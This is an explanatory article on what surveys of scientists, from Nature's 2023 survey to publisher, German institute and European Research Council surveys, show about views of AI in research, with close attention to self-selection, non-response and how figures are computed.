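# What surveys of scientists show about their views of AI's effect on science

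## Nature's 2023 survey and how to read a survey of researchers

In surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), scientists report what the technology does for their own work and what they expect it to do to science as a whole. These surveys became common after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request. Journals, publishers, research organisations and AI companies have since surveyed thousands of researchers. Most of the answers express both hope and worry, but the balance varies widely between surveys, and much of that variation comes from how the organisers recruited respondents.

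Surveys of scientists about AI are usually compared with one that the journal Nature published in September 2023. Its journalists asked researchers around the world whether they studied or used AI, how often they used chatbots and similar tools at work, what benefits and harms they saw in the technology, and what kept them from using it more. Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the raw data in *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work*, the fullest independent account of the survey. They report that more than half of the respondents expected AI tools to be very important or essential to their fields within a decade.

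Nature's survey is prominent partly because it came early. Earlier evidence came from small studies such as *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields* (2023), a set of interviews in which scientists already spoke of faster coding and literature review, but also of biased results, fake data and large numbers of worthless papers. The introduction to Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers*, a 2024 survey by an American non-profit research group, still mentions only "a handful of studies" on how researchers were responding, and lists Nature's first. Nature also released the raw answers so that outsiders could recompute the results. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), on scientists at two German organisations, directly compares its own list of AI uses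 with Nature's.

### Two kinds of AI

The word "AI" covers tools that have little in common in daily research. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or code on request. A specialised AI model does one scientific task. For example, AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In *The use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Communication*, Nassi-Calò (2025) interprets the prize as a sign that AI has gained scientific legitimacy.

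*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, found that researchers use general language models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models to generate predictions, new data and classifications within one field. A biologist thinking of AlphaFold and a historian thinking of ChatGPT can therefore give opposite answers to a question about "AI in research" even if they agree about both tools.

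Nature asked about the effects of machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person) and asked separate questions about generative AI. The two categories overlap, since chatbots are built with machine learning, but a percentage from one set of questions cannot be substituted for a percentage from the other. Later surveys used different categories. Ithaka S+R gave its respondents a definition of generative AI that listed both ChatGPT and BioMedLM, a language model for biomedicine. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition asked about AI tools in general.

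### Who answered

Nature's journalists emailed survey invitations to more than 40,000 scientists who had published papers between September and December 2022. They also invited readers of the Nature Briefing, the journal's email newsletter. About 5% of the emailed scientists responded. Together, the two groups gave 2,728 responses, of which 1,801 were complete. Dorta-González and colleagues then removed inactive researchers and people who had not said whether they studied or used AI, which left 1,659. (Their tables cover 1,649, a negligible difference.) Even if all 1,659 had responded through the emails, they would be only about 4% of the scientists emailed.

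The remaining respondents were unusual in that 48% said their research directly involved studying or developing AI. Only 12% worked in computing or information science, so at least three quarters of those who worked on AI were in other disciplines. Another 18% of respondents worked in biomedical, clinical or health research, and 2% in the humanities. Men made up 71% of respondents, and 64% of respondents worked at universities. Advanced-career researchers made up 39% and early-career researchers 25%. Europe accounted for 32% of respondents, Asia for 27% and North America for 19%.

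Researchers who worked on AI did not always use chatbots. A third of the respondents had never used generative AI at work, and another 27% had used it only a few times, while 11% used it more than once a week and 6% every day. The question gave tools of 2023 as examples (ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM, Midjourney and LLaMA), and people answered it less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

One of the published percentages also shows why readers need to check the denominator. In the re-analysis, 39% of researchers (644 of 1,649) felt that something prevented them or their team from using or developing AI as much as they wanted. That figure is correct as a share of all 1,649, but 375 of them have no recorded answer to the question. Among those who do, the share is 51%.

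### The benefits and the four fears

The main benefits respondents saw in AI were faster data processing, faster computation, and savings of time and money. Soochan's *The Effect of AI on Research* reports that about 55% agreed that AI saves time and money. For generative AI, Nassi-Calò lists help with writing code, brainstorming research ideas and drafting papers, and Soochan adds help for researchers whose first language is not English. Only 16% of respondents thought AI adequate for peer review, the vetting of papers by fellow experts before publication.

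Respondents also had four main fears about AI, which were that it leads scientists to rely on recognising patterns without understanding them, that it entrenches bias, that it makes fraud easier, and that careless use produces irreproducible results, meaning findings that others cannot obtain when they repeat the work. Soochan reports that 69% agreed with the first, in answer to the questions about machine learning. Close to 70% worried that generative AI would spread misinformation, mistakes and plagiarism. This worry is partly about hallucinations, the false statements or invented references that an AI system presents as fact. A scientist who thinks a harm is rare and one who sees it every week may both agree that AI *can* lead to it, so 69% agreement does not show how common the harm is.

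The fear about understanding arises because a machine learning model can use regularities in its training data to predict new cases accurately without explaining their causes. AlphaFold 2, for example, can predict a protein's shape without explaining why the chain folds that way. Such predictions are valuable, but scientists may mistake them for understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call this an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand more about the world than they do. They attribute AI's appeal to its promise of making scientists more productive and more objective, and they argue that the same tools can exploit the limits of human thinking. A field that relies on them may stop looking for alternative approaches and so "produce more but understand less". This is an argument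 about a risk, and the survey figure shows only that many scientists found some version of it plausible.

Bias comes in through the training data. Suppose a team trains a model to spot skin cancer using photographs that mostly show pale skin. The model sees few tumours on dark skin, so it misses more of them there, but its average score may still look excellent because the test photographs have the same imbalance. Researchers who rely on its output then carry the error into their own findings. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* points out that bias can compound with generative AI, because today's systems are already producing the text on which developers will train later ones.

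AI makes fraud easier because it makes convincing fakes easier to produce. Liu Xiaoming of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who studies how to detect anomalies in data, described a suspicious case to Cui, Chen and Wang (2026) for *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范*, an article on academic norms in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily. A manuscript he was reviewing on a city's road traffic had curves as smooth as a textbook illustration. Real traffic data are ragged because sensors fail, clocks drift and the weather changes. He asked for the original sampling rate and how missing values had been treated, but got no direct answer. This gave him grounds for suspicion, though not proof. He said older forms of misconduct mostly altered real data and often left traces. Now an author can have AI remove the noise, fill the gaps and smooth the jumps until each point looks plausible but the data as a whole no longer reflect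 what happened.

Results can be irreproducible without anyone being dishonest. Soochan singles out data leakage, which happens when researchers fail to keep the data that train a model separate from the data that test it. For example, if X-rays from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a model that diagnoses pneumonia can score well by recognising the patient. The published accuracy is then too high, and it falls when another hospital tries the model on new patients. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, says outsiders also struggle to repeat studies step by step because many AI systems are black boxes whose workings nobody can inspect, and the companies behind the commercial ones disclose little about them.

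The third route is statistical. Many fields conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effect still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one "significant" result. In Liu (2026), *AI与人*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the political scientist David Lazer warns that AI agents can build and test dozens of variations on an analysis within minutes, and that a dishonest researcher can then present the one that worked as the original plan. The statistician Nick Fishman argues in the same report that AI could also end this practice, because it makes it easy to run every reasonable analysis and publish them all.

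Research using one American health dataset, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, is an example of mass-produced papers. According to a University of Surrey press release, the number of papers using the dataset to link a single predictor with a health condition rose from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024. Many of the later papers ignored more realistic explanations with several causes, and some used narrow slices of the data without justification. Chatbots may not explain the whole rise, because the first jump came in 2022 and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

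### Sampling error and non-response

A common way to judge how far the opinions of the 1,659 respondents represent those of scientists in general is to quote a sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population it comes from. For a share near one half, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of answers. For n = 1,659, this is about 2.4 percentage points either way. If Nature had drawn 1,659 scientists at random and all had answered, a result of 50% would have meant that the true figure very probably lay between about 47.6% and 52.4%.

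But most of the scientists whom Nature emailed did not reply, and the formula does not account for them. Suppose 1,000 people are invited, 50 reply, and 25 of those agree with a statement. From the replies alone, the true share who agree among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the other 950 agree, to 97.5%, if all of them do. Collecting more replies at the same response rate would not narrow this range, because its width always equals the share of people who did not reply.

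Even a moderate difference between those who answer and those who do not can cause an error much larger than the sampling error. If half of the respondents agree but only 30% of nonrespondents would have, the true share is 31%, and the survey is off by 19 points, about eight times the nominal margin of error.

Some such difference is likely, because respondents decide for themselves whether to take part. Survey researchers call this self-selection, and it tends to over-represent people with strong views or a special interest in the subject. The 48% of respondents who worked on AI fit the pattern. If, for illustration, 20% of the invited scientists worked on AI and the overall response rate was 5%, AI researchers would have had to reply at a rate of 12%, and everyone else at a little over 3%, for AI researchers to make up 48% of the replies. A gap of that size is plausible for an email with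 AI in its subject. It is harder to predict which way self-selection shifts the opinions reported. People who work on AI may be keener on it than their colleagues, or better informed about how it fails, and scientists who detest it also have a motive to reply.

This is not unique to Nature's survey. Ithaka S+R invited 90,091 American academics, received 2,459 complete responses and reported a margin of error of 2%. That margin is correct for a random sample of that size, but fewer than 3% of the people invited answered. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from possible differences between those who answered and those who didn't, which the margin of error doesn't measure.

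### What the re-analysis can correct

Dorta-González and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by using regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Their outcome was how often a researcher used generative AI at work, from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). They took its logarithm so that differences could be read roughly as percentages. Advanced-career researchers scored about 19% lower than early-career ones, women about 7% lower than men, and people who worked on AI about 12% higher than people who did not.

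The regression does correct for the mix of people within the sample. For instance, if the women who replied were less likely than the men to be AI developers, a plain comparison of women and men would mix the gender difference with the difference between developers and others. The regression separates the two. But the percentages refer to points on a five-step scale, not hours or numbers of queries. The most striking one, a 45% higher score for members of government advisory groups than for government researchers, is based on 11 people. All the factors together account for about a quarter of the variation in use.

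Researchers who reported barriers to using AI scored 11% higher on use, which the paper attributes to a drive to overcome obstacles. A simpler explanation, that people who try to use a tool a lot are the ones who discover the barriers, seems at least as likely.

No regression on the replies can recover the views of people who never replied, so the paper overstates what its method can do when it describes it as "overcoming the potential biases inherent in AI-centric circles". Controlling for whether respondents work on AI makes the remaining comparisons fairer only if the respondents in each group resemble the non-respondents in the same group. A senior ecologist who completes a questionnaire about AI may well be more curious about the subject than one who deletes the email, and the dataset doesn't include a measure of curiosity. If older scientists replied only when they were already enthusiasts,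 the true gap in AI use between career stages would be wider than the estimate.

The regression also doesn't adjust the opinion results, because its outcome is frequency of use. The 55% who saw savings of time and money and the 69% who feared reliance on patterns without understanding are still raw shares of the people who chose to answer. An analyst who knew how many of the invited scientists worked on AI could reweight them. Suppose 70% of AI researchers and 40% of the others agreed with a statement. The raw result with Nature's mix of respondents would be 54%. If AI researchers made up only 20% of the invited scientists, reweighting would lower the result to 46%. The analyst would still have to assume that non-respondents in each group think like the respondents. Surveyors could test that assumption by picking some non-respondents at random and pursuing them until most have answered.

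## Publishers' surveys from 2024 to 2026: more use and more worry

Several of the largest surveys since Nature's came from academic publishers, which can contact the many researchers who write and review for them. Wiley, Elsevier, Springer Nature and Oxford University Press collected about 30,000 responses between the winter of 2023–24 and 2026. Most respondents used AI by the end of that period and many found it useful, but few trusted what it produced. Wiley has suggested that the distrust arises because researchers become more cautious as they gain experience with the tools.

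### Wiley's two studies

The first of Wiley's ExplanAItions studies took place in 2024 and had three stages, according to *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025), an announcement carried by the American standards body NISO. Wiley surveyed 1,043 researchers in March and April about their attitudes and behaviour. It then interviewed 18 people to refine a list of possible uses of AI, and in August and September it asked 4,946 researchers about the 43 uses on the list. Wiley paid for tree planting for each response. Chemistry World reported that nearly all the respondents had submitted an article for publication or planned to do so soon, so the results describe researchers who publish. infoDOCKET's *How are researchers using AI?* (2025) reports that 27% were early-career researchers.

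AI use was still limited in 2024. NISO's *ExplanAItions* (2025) reports that most respondents knew ChatGPT but few knew other tools, and 63% said unclear rules or a lack of training kept them from using generative AI as much as they would like. Still, more than half expected AI to become mainstream within two years in 34 of the 43 uses surveyed.

Wiley surveyed another 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and published the main changes in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025).

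| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI tools | 57% | 84% |
| Use for research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% |
| Worry about inaccuracy and hallucinations | 51% | 64% |
| Worry about privacy and security | 47% | 58% |
| Share of uses in which researchers thought AI outperformed people | over half | under a third |

In 2025, 85% also said AI had made them more efficient, and nearly three quarters said it had improved both the quantity and quality of their work. The 85% is presumably a share of AI users, since only 84% of respondents used AI at all. That would be about 71% of all respondents.

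Wiley's figure in the last row of the table is a share of uses, not of respondents. *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find*, a summary of a story on the technology news site The Register, instead reports that 53% of respondents in 2024 thought AI already exceeded human abilities. Wiley seems to have counted the uses for which a majority of respondents rated AI above people, and such a count can exaggerate a change of opinion. If the share of respondents who preferred AI fell from 52% in 2024 to 48% in 2025 for each of ten of the 43 uses, all ten would drop out of the count. Wiley's figure would then fall by 23 percentage points, although opinion on those uses had moved by only four. Researchers probably did become less impressed, but the size of the fall in the table may be a poor measure of how much.

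### Does experience breed caution?

Wiley attributes the increase in worry to "increased hands-on experience". This is plausible, because someone who has never asked a chatbot for references may not know how convincing an invented one looks, and more researchers were using AI for work in which such errors matter. But the surveys show only that use and worry both rose between them, which could have happened in at least three other ways.

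One possible explanation for the 13-point increase in worry about inaccuracy is that Wiley put similar questions to different people each time, a design called a repeated cross-section. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because with random samples of these sizes the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 2.4 points, or 3.6 if the 2024 figure came from the smaller spring survey. A change in who chose to reply could matter much more. *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025) found that 64% of Chinese researchers but only 25% of American ones believed AI empowered them. If Chinese researchers' share of a sample rose by 20 points and Americans' share fell by the same amount, overall agreement would rise by about eight points without anyone changing their mind.

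Worry among users could also have risen because cautious people tend to adopt a technology later than enthusiasts do. This can explain the rise only if Wiley's worry figures cover users alone, because figures for all respondents would already have included worried people before they started using AI. Even then, late adoption explains only part of the rise. If existing users kept their opinions while users grew from 57% to 84% of researchers, about 91% of new users would have to be worried about inaccuracy for that worry to rise from 51% to 64% among all users. The same calculation for privacy and security gives 81%. Both shares are high for people who have just decided to use the tools.

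Wider publicity about AI's errors may also have contributed. Researchers read about invented references and retracted papers whether or not they use AI, so those stories could have made everyone more worried in the same year that use happened to grow.

Comparisons between groups of researchers don't fit a simple version of Wiley's claim, that experience makes researchers cautious. In Wiley's 2025 study, 58% of corporate researchers said their organisation provided AI tools, against 40% of all respondents, and corporate researchers thought AI outperformed people in 50% of uses, against an average of 30%. Wiley itself concluded from the corporate results that better access and support can help researchers "move beyond cautious experimentation".

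Other surveys have also found that groups that use AI more view it more favorably. In Elsevier's survey of 2023–24, described in *The current AI landscape*, 37% of researchers and 26% of clinicians had used AI for work, and researchers were also more likely to welcome it (41% against 32%). Men were more likely than women both to have used AI for work and to welcome it. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of 816 authors of research articles, found that the groups that made more use of language models saw lower risks in them.

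These comparisons don't refute Wiley's findings either, because people who like AI are more likely to start using it. An enthusiast may lose some confidence after months of use and still think better of AI than a colleague who has never tried it. Respondents can also rate AI above people at a task and still worry about its mistakes.

Comparing worry by how much and how long respondents had used AI would be the simplest useful check. Wiley's announcement of the 2025 results did not include this comparison. If worry had risen as much among people who never used AI as among regular users, publicity or a change in the sample would be a likelier cause than experience with AI. But data from a single year could not show whether users became worried before or after they started using it.

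To test whether using AI makes researchers more worried, Wiley would need a panel, in which the same people answer each year. It could then compare people who took up AI between two surveys with people whose use had not changed. If the new users were already worried before they took it up, late adoption would be the better explanation. If worry rose more among them than among the others, that would support Wiley's explanation. A university could get stronger evidence from an experiment, by giving some research groups, chosen at random, an AI tool six months before the rest and then asking both sets of groups about hallucinations. The evidence Wiley has announced shows that researchers became more worried, but not how much of the increase came from using AI.

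### Elsevier and Springer Nature

Elsevier's results also show how much a usage figure depends on the question. In the winter of 2023–24, Elsevier asked 3,118 researchers and clinicians whether they had used an AI product, or an AI feature of a product they used regularly, and whether they had done so for work. According to *科研之信* (2025), a Chinese-hosted copy of Elsevier's report, the second survey ran online in August and September 2025. Elsevier recruited 3,234 researchers and research leaders by email and weighted their answers by geography. The share of researchers using AI for work rose from 37% in the first survey to 58% in the second.

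Wiley's 84% dates from the same August. Much of the 26-point gap between Wiley's figure and Elsevier's is probably due to wording, because Wiley counted any use of AI tools while Elsevier counted use at work. Wiley's figure for research and publication tasks was 62%, close to Elsevier's.

The two Elsevier surveys asked about benefit and harm differently. The first asked about people's "overall feelings about the impact of AI on your area of work". Among those who had heard of AI, 49% had mixed feelings, 36% welcomed it and 1% saw mostly drawbacks. In the second survey, 58% said AI already saved them time, but only 22% considered AI tools trustworthy and 39% called them unreliable. On ethics, 23% thought developers had built the tools ethically and 38% thought they had not. A scientist who finds AI useful but unreliable would have chosen "mixed" in the first survey and "unreliable" in the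 second, so the difference between 1% and 39% does not show that criticism grew by that much.

Differences between countries in 2025 were larger than most of the changes over time. In China, 60% of researchers thought AI could improve the quality of their work, compared with 22% in the United States and 17% in Britain. The gap was smaller on whether AI could save them time, with 79% in China, 54% in the United States and 57% in Britain saying it could. In China, 20% thought AI would increase trust in research, compared with 7% of American and British researchers. Any worldwide average therefore depends heavily on how many respondents come from China and how the publisher weights them.

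Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, ran the largest of these surveys in March 2026 with Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), the announcement of the results, reports 10,480 qualified responses from 117 countries or economies. The announcement omits the survey questions and how the partners recruited respondents. Nearly half of respondents often used AI to gather information and to edit. They used it less to review papers and to decide where to submit.

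Springer Nature emphasises a gap between career stages. About 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and improve papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. But the gap may be mainly between the most senior researchers and everyone else. If nearly half of all respondents were frequent users, people with between three and 20 years' experience must have used AI about as much as the newest researchers, or more. In 2023–24, Elsevier similarly found that use for work peaked among people with six to ten years' experience.

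Nearly two thirds of Springer Nature's respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with AI for finding relevant content. The company also reported continuing concern about the accuracy and reliability of AI's recommendations, but its announcement gave no percentage. General-purpose models made up 76% of the tools respondents mentioned, and only 11% of respondents had institutional funding for their main tool. Respondents' doubts may therefore be more about free chatbots than about products built for research.

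### Oxford University Press and disclosure

Oxford University Press's September 2026 survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide focused on disclosure, which means telling a journal and its readers how AI was used in a paper. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 64% found AI beneficial to their research, but only 20% trusted what it generated and 26% considered its summaries of the literature accurate. One way they coped was by checking, and 80% said they always cross-checked AI's output. That figure may be too high, since few researchers would want to admit that they don't.

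The press asked, "How often do you use AI tools in your academic research?" and weighted the results by region. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents in the arts and humanities never used AI, compared with 15% in science, technology and medicine and 18% in the social sciences. Use was already common in 2024, when 76% of the more than 2,000 researchers in the press's survey used some form of AI tool, according to The Bookseller's *More than three quarters of researchers use AI in their research*. That figure included machine translation, which may be why it was so much higher than Wiley's 57% in the same year. A quarter of the 2024 respondents worried that AI would reduce the need for critical thinking in research and damage those skills, which is similar to the fear about lost understanding in Nature's survey.

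In 2026, 74% of respondents were unsure what AI use they should disclose, and journals are partly responsible. Of the 1,119 people who had published an article in the previous year, 42% said the journal had asked whether they had used AI, 40% said it had not and 18% were unsure. The survey also found that 52% of recent book authors and 61% of grant applicants had not been asked.

Authors also have reasons not to disclose their use of AI. 44% feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work, and one respondent said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable". Only 36% kept a record of how they used AI during a project. Without a record, an author has to remember months of prompts and edits when the manuscript is ready, so even a clear rule would not guarantee an accurate statement.

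Some evidence of how much AI use goes undisclosed comes from documents rather than surveys. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, looked for AI-generated writing in nearly all American doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found it in 29% of the 2026 dissertations, but fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. So at most about one in six of the dissertations with AI writing disclosed it. False positives are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the researchers found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023. The disclosure rate for journal articles could be different, since few universities had an identifiable policy on AI in dissertation research.

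Authors who hide their use of AI from a journal may also hesitate to report it in a survey run by the journal's publisher, so publishers' usage figures could be too low. Self-selection by people interested in AI, however, would tend to make the figures too high.

### What the publishers stand to gain

All four publishers have a commercial interest in AI. Wiley works with AI developers and supplies them with content. Elsevier sells AI products that draw on scientific and medical literature, and Springer Nature says it is developing its own AI tools. Publishers also write the rules for authors. UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* (2025) describes how Wiley justified the AI guidelines it issued in October 2025 with its own finding that 73% of researchers wanted guidance from publishers. Oxford University Press announced its survey and updated guidelines together.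 Springer Nature published a framework on AI the same day, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026).

Publishers can profit from both the hope and the worry in these results, by selling AI tools to scientists who find AI useful and offering tools built on peer-reviewed articles to those who distrust general chatbots. When Elsevier asked researchers what would give them more confidence in an AI tool, 55% chose training on high-quality peer-reviewed content, which Elsevier publishes. Springer Nature took its respondents' doubts about accuracy as evidence that "trusted content" and tailored tools are important.

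A publisher's commercial interest is more likely to influence which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the headline than to make the percentages false. For example, the 73% who looked to publishers for guidelines may include people who would prefer to get them from their university or a scientific society.

Publishers can reach authors in many countries and disciplines at little cost. Springer Nature's survey drew more than six times as many qualified responses as the 1,659 that Dorta-González and colleagues could analyse from Nature's 2023 survey. But response rates can be very low. For *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), the physics publisher IOP Publishing contacted 30,570 people who had recently reviewed or co-authored a paper for its journals. After two reminders, 348 (1.1%) had responded. IOP Publishing reported both numbers, but the four larger publishers reported only how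 many people had answered, not how many they had invited, so readers can't tell whether their response rates were any better.

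## Surveys of defined groups of researchers

Some survey organisers invite everyone on a complete list, such as an employer's staff or a funder's grant holders, so they know how many people did not reply. They often also know each person's age, gender and field, so they can check whether respondents resemble the whole group and adjust the results if they do not. This check covers only what the list records, so it cannot detect whether AI enthusiasts are overrepresented among respondents. One employer's staff may also differ from scientists elsewhere, so the results may not apply more widely.

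### The Max Planck and Fraunhofer survey

In June 2024 all employees of two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, were invited to take an anonymous survey about AI at work. The Max Planck Society mainly does basic research, while the Fraunhofer Society does applied research, much of it for companies. Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues (2026) analysed the 6,215 complete responses from researchers in *Who uses AI in research, and for what?* The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, which led the study, describes these responses as broadly representative of the two organisations, though its summary gives no response rate.

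Of these researchers, 69.2% expected AI to transform or revolutionise their field within a decade. Nature's respondents also had high expectations, but nearly half of them worked on AI. The German result suggests that high expectations are common even when organisers invite researchers regardless of their interest in AI.

Asked about society as a whole, 40.6% of respondents said AI tools offered more opportunities than risks, 22.2% saw more risks, and the other 37% took neither side. At least 29% must therefore have expected AI to transform their field without thinking that its opportunities for society outweighed its risks. Researchers also disagreed about AI's long-run effects on breakthroughs, skills and fairness in research.

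Researchers who used AI were more positive than non-users about its effects on research quality, skills and society. The publishers' surveys found a similar pattern, and in both cases the users may have been optimistic about AI before they started using it.

Researchers in Germany most commonly used AI to test ideas, write code and draft papers. Nature's respondents had named much the same uses for generative AI, so how a survey recruits people may affect the uses they report less than the opinions they report. Frequency of use differed more. A third of Nature's respondents had never used generative AI at work and 6% used it every day, whereas 22.2% of the German researchers never used AI for work and 25.9% used it at least daily. The German survey took place later and asked about AI tools in general, which can include translation software and specialised models.

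Half of the German researchers (50.4%) used AI to work faster, but only 21.0% passed a test of prompting, which means writing instructions for a language model. Respondents saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and were asked to write a prompt that would get a model to identify it. A prompt passed if at least one of ten attempts with a model produced the right answer or a suggestion to upload the picture.

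The pass mark was low, because a prompt that worked only 10% of the time had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing. But the test was a single unusual task, and a researcher who struggles to describe a picture in words may still be good at using AI to fix code. People with training in prompting did much better, although those who seek out training may already be more practised.

Women used AI for research less than men did. The institute attributes the gap to familiarity with the tools. It rules out differences in ability and negative beliefs about AI, and reports that women who start using the tools find them as helpful as men do. Marina Chugunova, the study's lead author, told Fisch (2026), in *It’s difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, that the data cannot explain why women are less likely to become familiar with the technology. People become familiar with a tool mostly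 by using it, so attributing women's lower use to lower familiarity comes close to restating the finding.

Chugunova also told Fisch that the researchers fell into three types, which she called line managers, analysts and "doers". The doers carry out manual and technical work, where AI offers little help, and they were the most sceptical. Managers tended to use AI to polish text. She said the main problem was the pressure to publish, which leads researchers to use language models to write more papers of poorer quality. But she said AI also benefits the humanities and social sciences by letting researchers analyse bodies of text that they could not analyse before.

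When researchers gave their top two reasons for not using AI more, the most common were legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a lack of suitable tools (16.6%). 58.7% looked to supranational bodies such as the European Union for guidance, and 51.3% to their own organisation. Most of Wiley's respondents wanted guidance from publishers, so researchers may want it from any body that a questionnaire mentions.

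### European grant holders and American academics

The European Research Council, which funds frontier research for the European Union, surveyed grant holders in October and November 2023 about the effects they expected AI to have on science by 2030 (*Foresight*, 2023). Among 14,829 funded projects, the council identified 1,046 that developed, used or studied AI. It surveyed the 1,034 researchers who led them, and 300 (29%) replied.

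That response rate is about six times the rate among the scientists Nature emailed. But the council left out the other 93% of its projects, so the survey would not have shown what its grant holders in general thought even if every invited researcher had replied. The results describe the views of successful scientists who already worked with AI, about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

These scientists expected both benefits and harms. Of the respondents, 88% thought AI was likely or highly likely to speed up science, and 74% thought it would make science more accurate. But 71% expected a lack of transparency and replicability, 71% expected more bias, and 66% expected science to rely more on models that find correlations. At least 59% must have expected both faster science and a lack of transparency and replicability. The most common expectation, held by 93%, was that AI would require ethical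 guidelines. The council listed this as an opportunity, though respondents who feared misuse would have agreed with it too.

Respondents could choose up to three benefits and three risks of generative AI from a list. Most chose help with repetitive work (85%) and lower language barriers (75%) as benefits. The risks they chose most often were false information (62%), damage to research integrity through plagiarism and similar practices (50%), and overreliance that would threaten critical thinking (46%).

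Respondents could choose at most three benefits, which makes the low figures hard to interpret. For example, 13% put generative AI's ability to pose research questions by 2030 among their top three, and others may have thought it possible but less important. The council, however, writes that only 13% believed generative AI could do this by 2030.

Opinions also varied by field. In the social sciences and humanities, 82% expected AI to widen inequalities between researchers and organisations, compared with 64% in the physical sciences and engineering and 56% in the life sciences. Life scientists were the most worried about false information. Physical scientists and engineers were the least likely to expect AI to write and review papers.

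Most respondents in 2023 thought of AI as an assistant. Seventy-six percent considered it unlikely that AI would carry out research from start to finish without people by 2030, and 59% considered it unlikely that AI would take over scientific jobs and severely affect careers by then.

Ithaka S+R, an American non-profit, surveyed a much larger group in late 2025. In July 2025, it announced on its *US Faculty Survey* page that it planned to send the questionnaire to over 210,000 people doing research at American colleges and universities. Its report, *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026), gives answers from 4,003. If the questionnaire went to as many people as planned, fewer than 2% of them are in the results. Surveying a defined group doesn't prevent non-response, but it does let readers see how much there was.

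Researchers in the survey were deeply divided over AI but agreed that they should disclose their use of it. They spread responsibility for governing AI across the whole scholarly system, which Ithaka S+R warns could leave gaps where nobody is accountable. Researchers may also find it easier to agree on disclosure in principle than in practice, because many of Oxford University Press's respondents were unsure what to disclose.

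### Differences between people and between tasks

Other surveys cover narrower populations but do not invite every member. *LLMs as Research Tools*, a 2024 survey by Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, recruited people through Semantic Scholar, a free search service for academic papers. This let the team verify that each respondent had published at least one paper. The sample is still self-selected, and the team kept only 816 of the 1,226 responses after checking them for completeness and quality.

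In this sample, 81% had used large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in their research, most often to find information and edit text, and least often to analyse or generate data. Junior researchers, non-White researchers and those whose first language is not English used the models more than their colleagues and saw greater benefits. The paper suggests that the models could make research fairer. This is plausible for language, since an editing tool helps scientists writing in a second language more than it helps native speakers. But the survey measured perceived benefits, and a tool available to everyone may raise the output expected of everyone.

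Women, non-binary researchers and senior researchers had greater ethical concerns, which Liao and colleagues consider a possible obstacle to adoption. The German study, in contrast, ruled out negative beliefs as the reason women used AI less. The two surveys may have measured different things. Fisch's interview with Chugunova refers to attitudes towards AI's effect on society, whereas Liao and colleagues asked about the ethics of using language models for research.

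Computer scientists were more comfortable than other respondents with disclosing their use of language models and had fewer ethical concerns. Respondents overall preferred models from non-profit or open-source developers to those from companies. Several members of the research team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops open models, but this alone is no reason to doubt the result.

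The clearest evidence on specific tasks comes from PhD students. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed answers to Nature's Graduate Survey from 3,785 students in science, technology, engineering, mathematics, medicine and health. The students took the survey in May and June 2025 after seeing it on the publisher's websites or receiving an email. They rated how comfortable they were with using AI tools for five tasks. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" responses and leaves out students who were neutral or did not know.

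| Task | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
| Tracking new literature | 43% | 35% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |

These averages could hide very different kinds of student, so Angelini and Lyrvall used latent class analysis. This method assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. It estimates from the answers each group's size and how likely its members are to give each response.

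The analysis divided the students into four groups. The largest, 44% of students, was more comfortable using AI to handle literature than for the other three tasks, which the paper calls a "division of labour". Another 34% were uncomfortable with AI for all four tasks, and most of them were very uncomfortable using it to write, analyse data or design experiments. A further 16% were comfortable with AI for almost everything, and 7% mostly answered "don't know".

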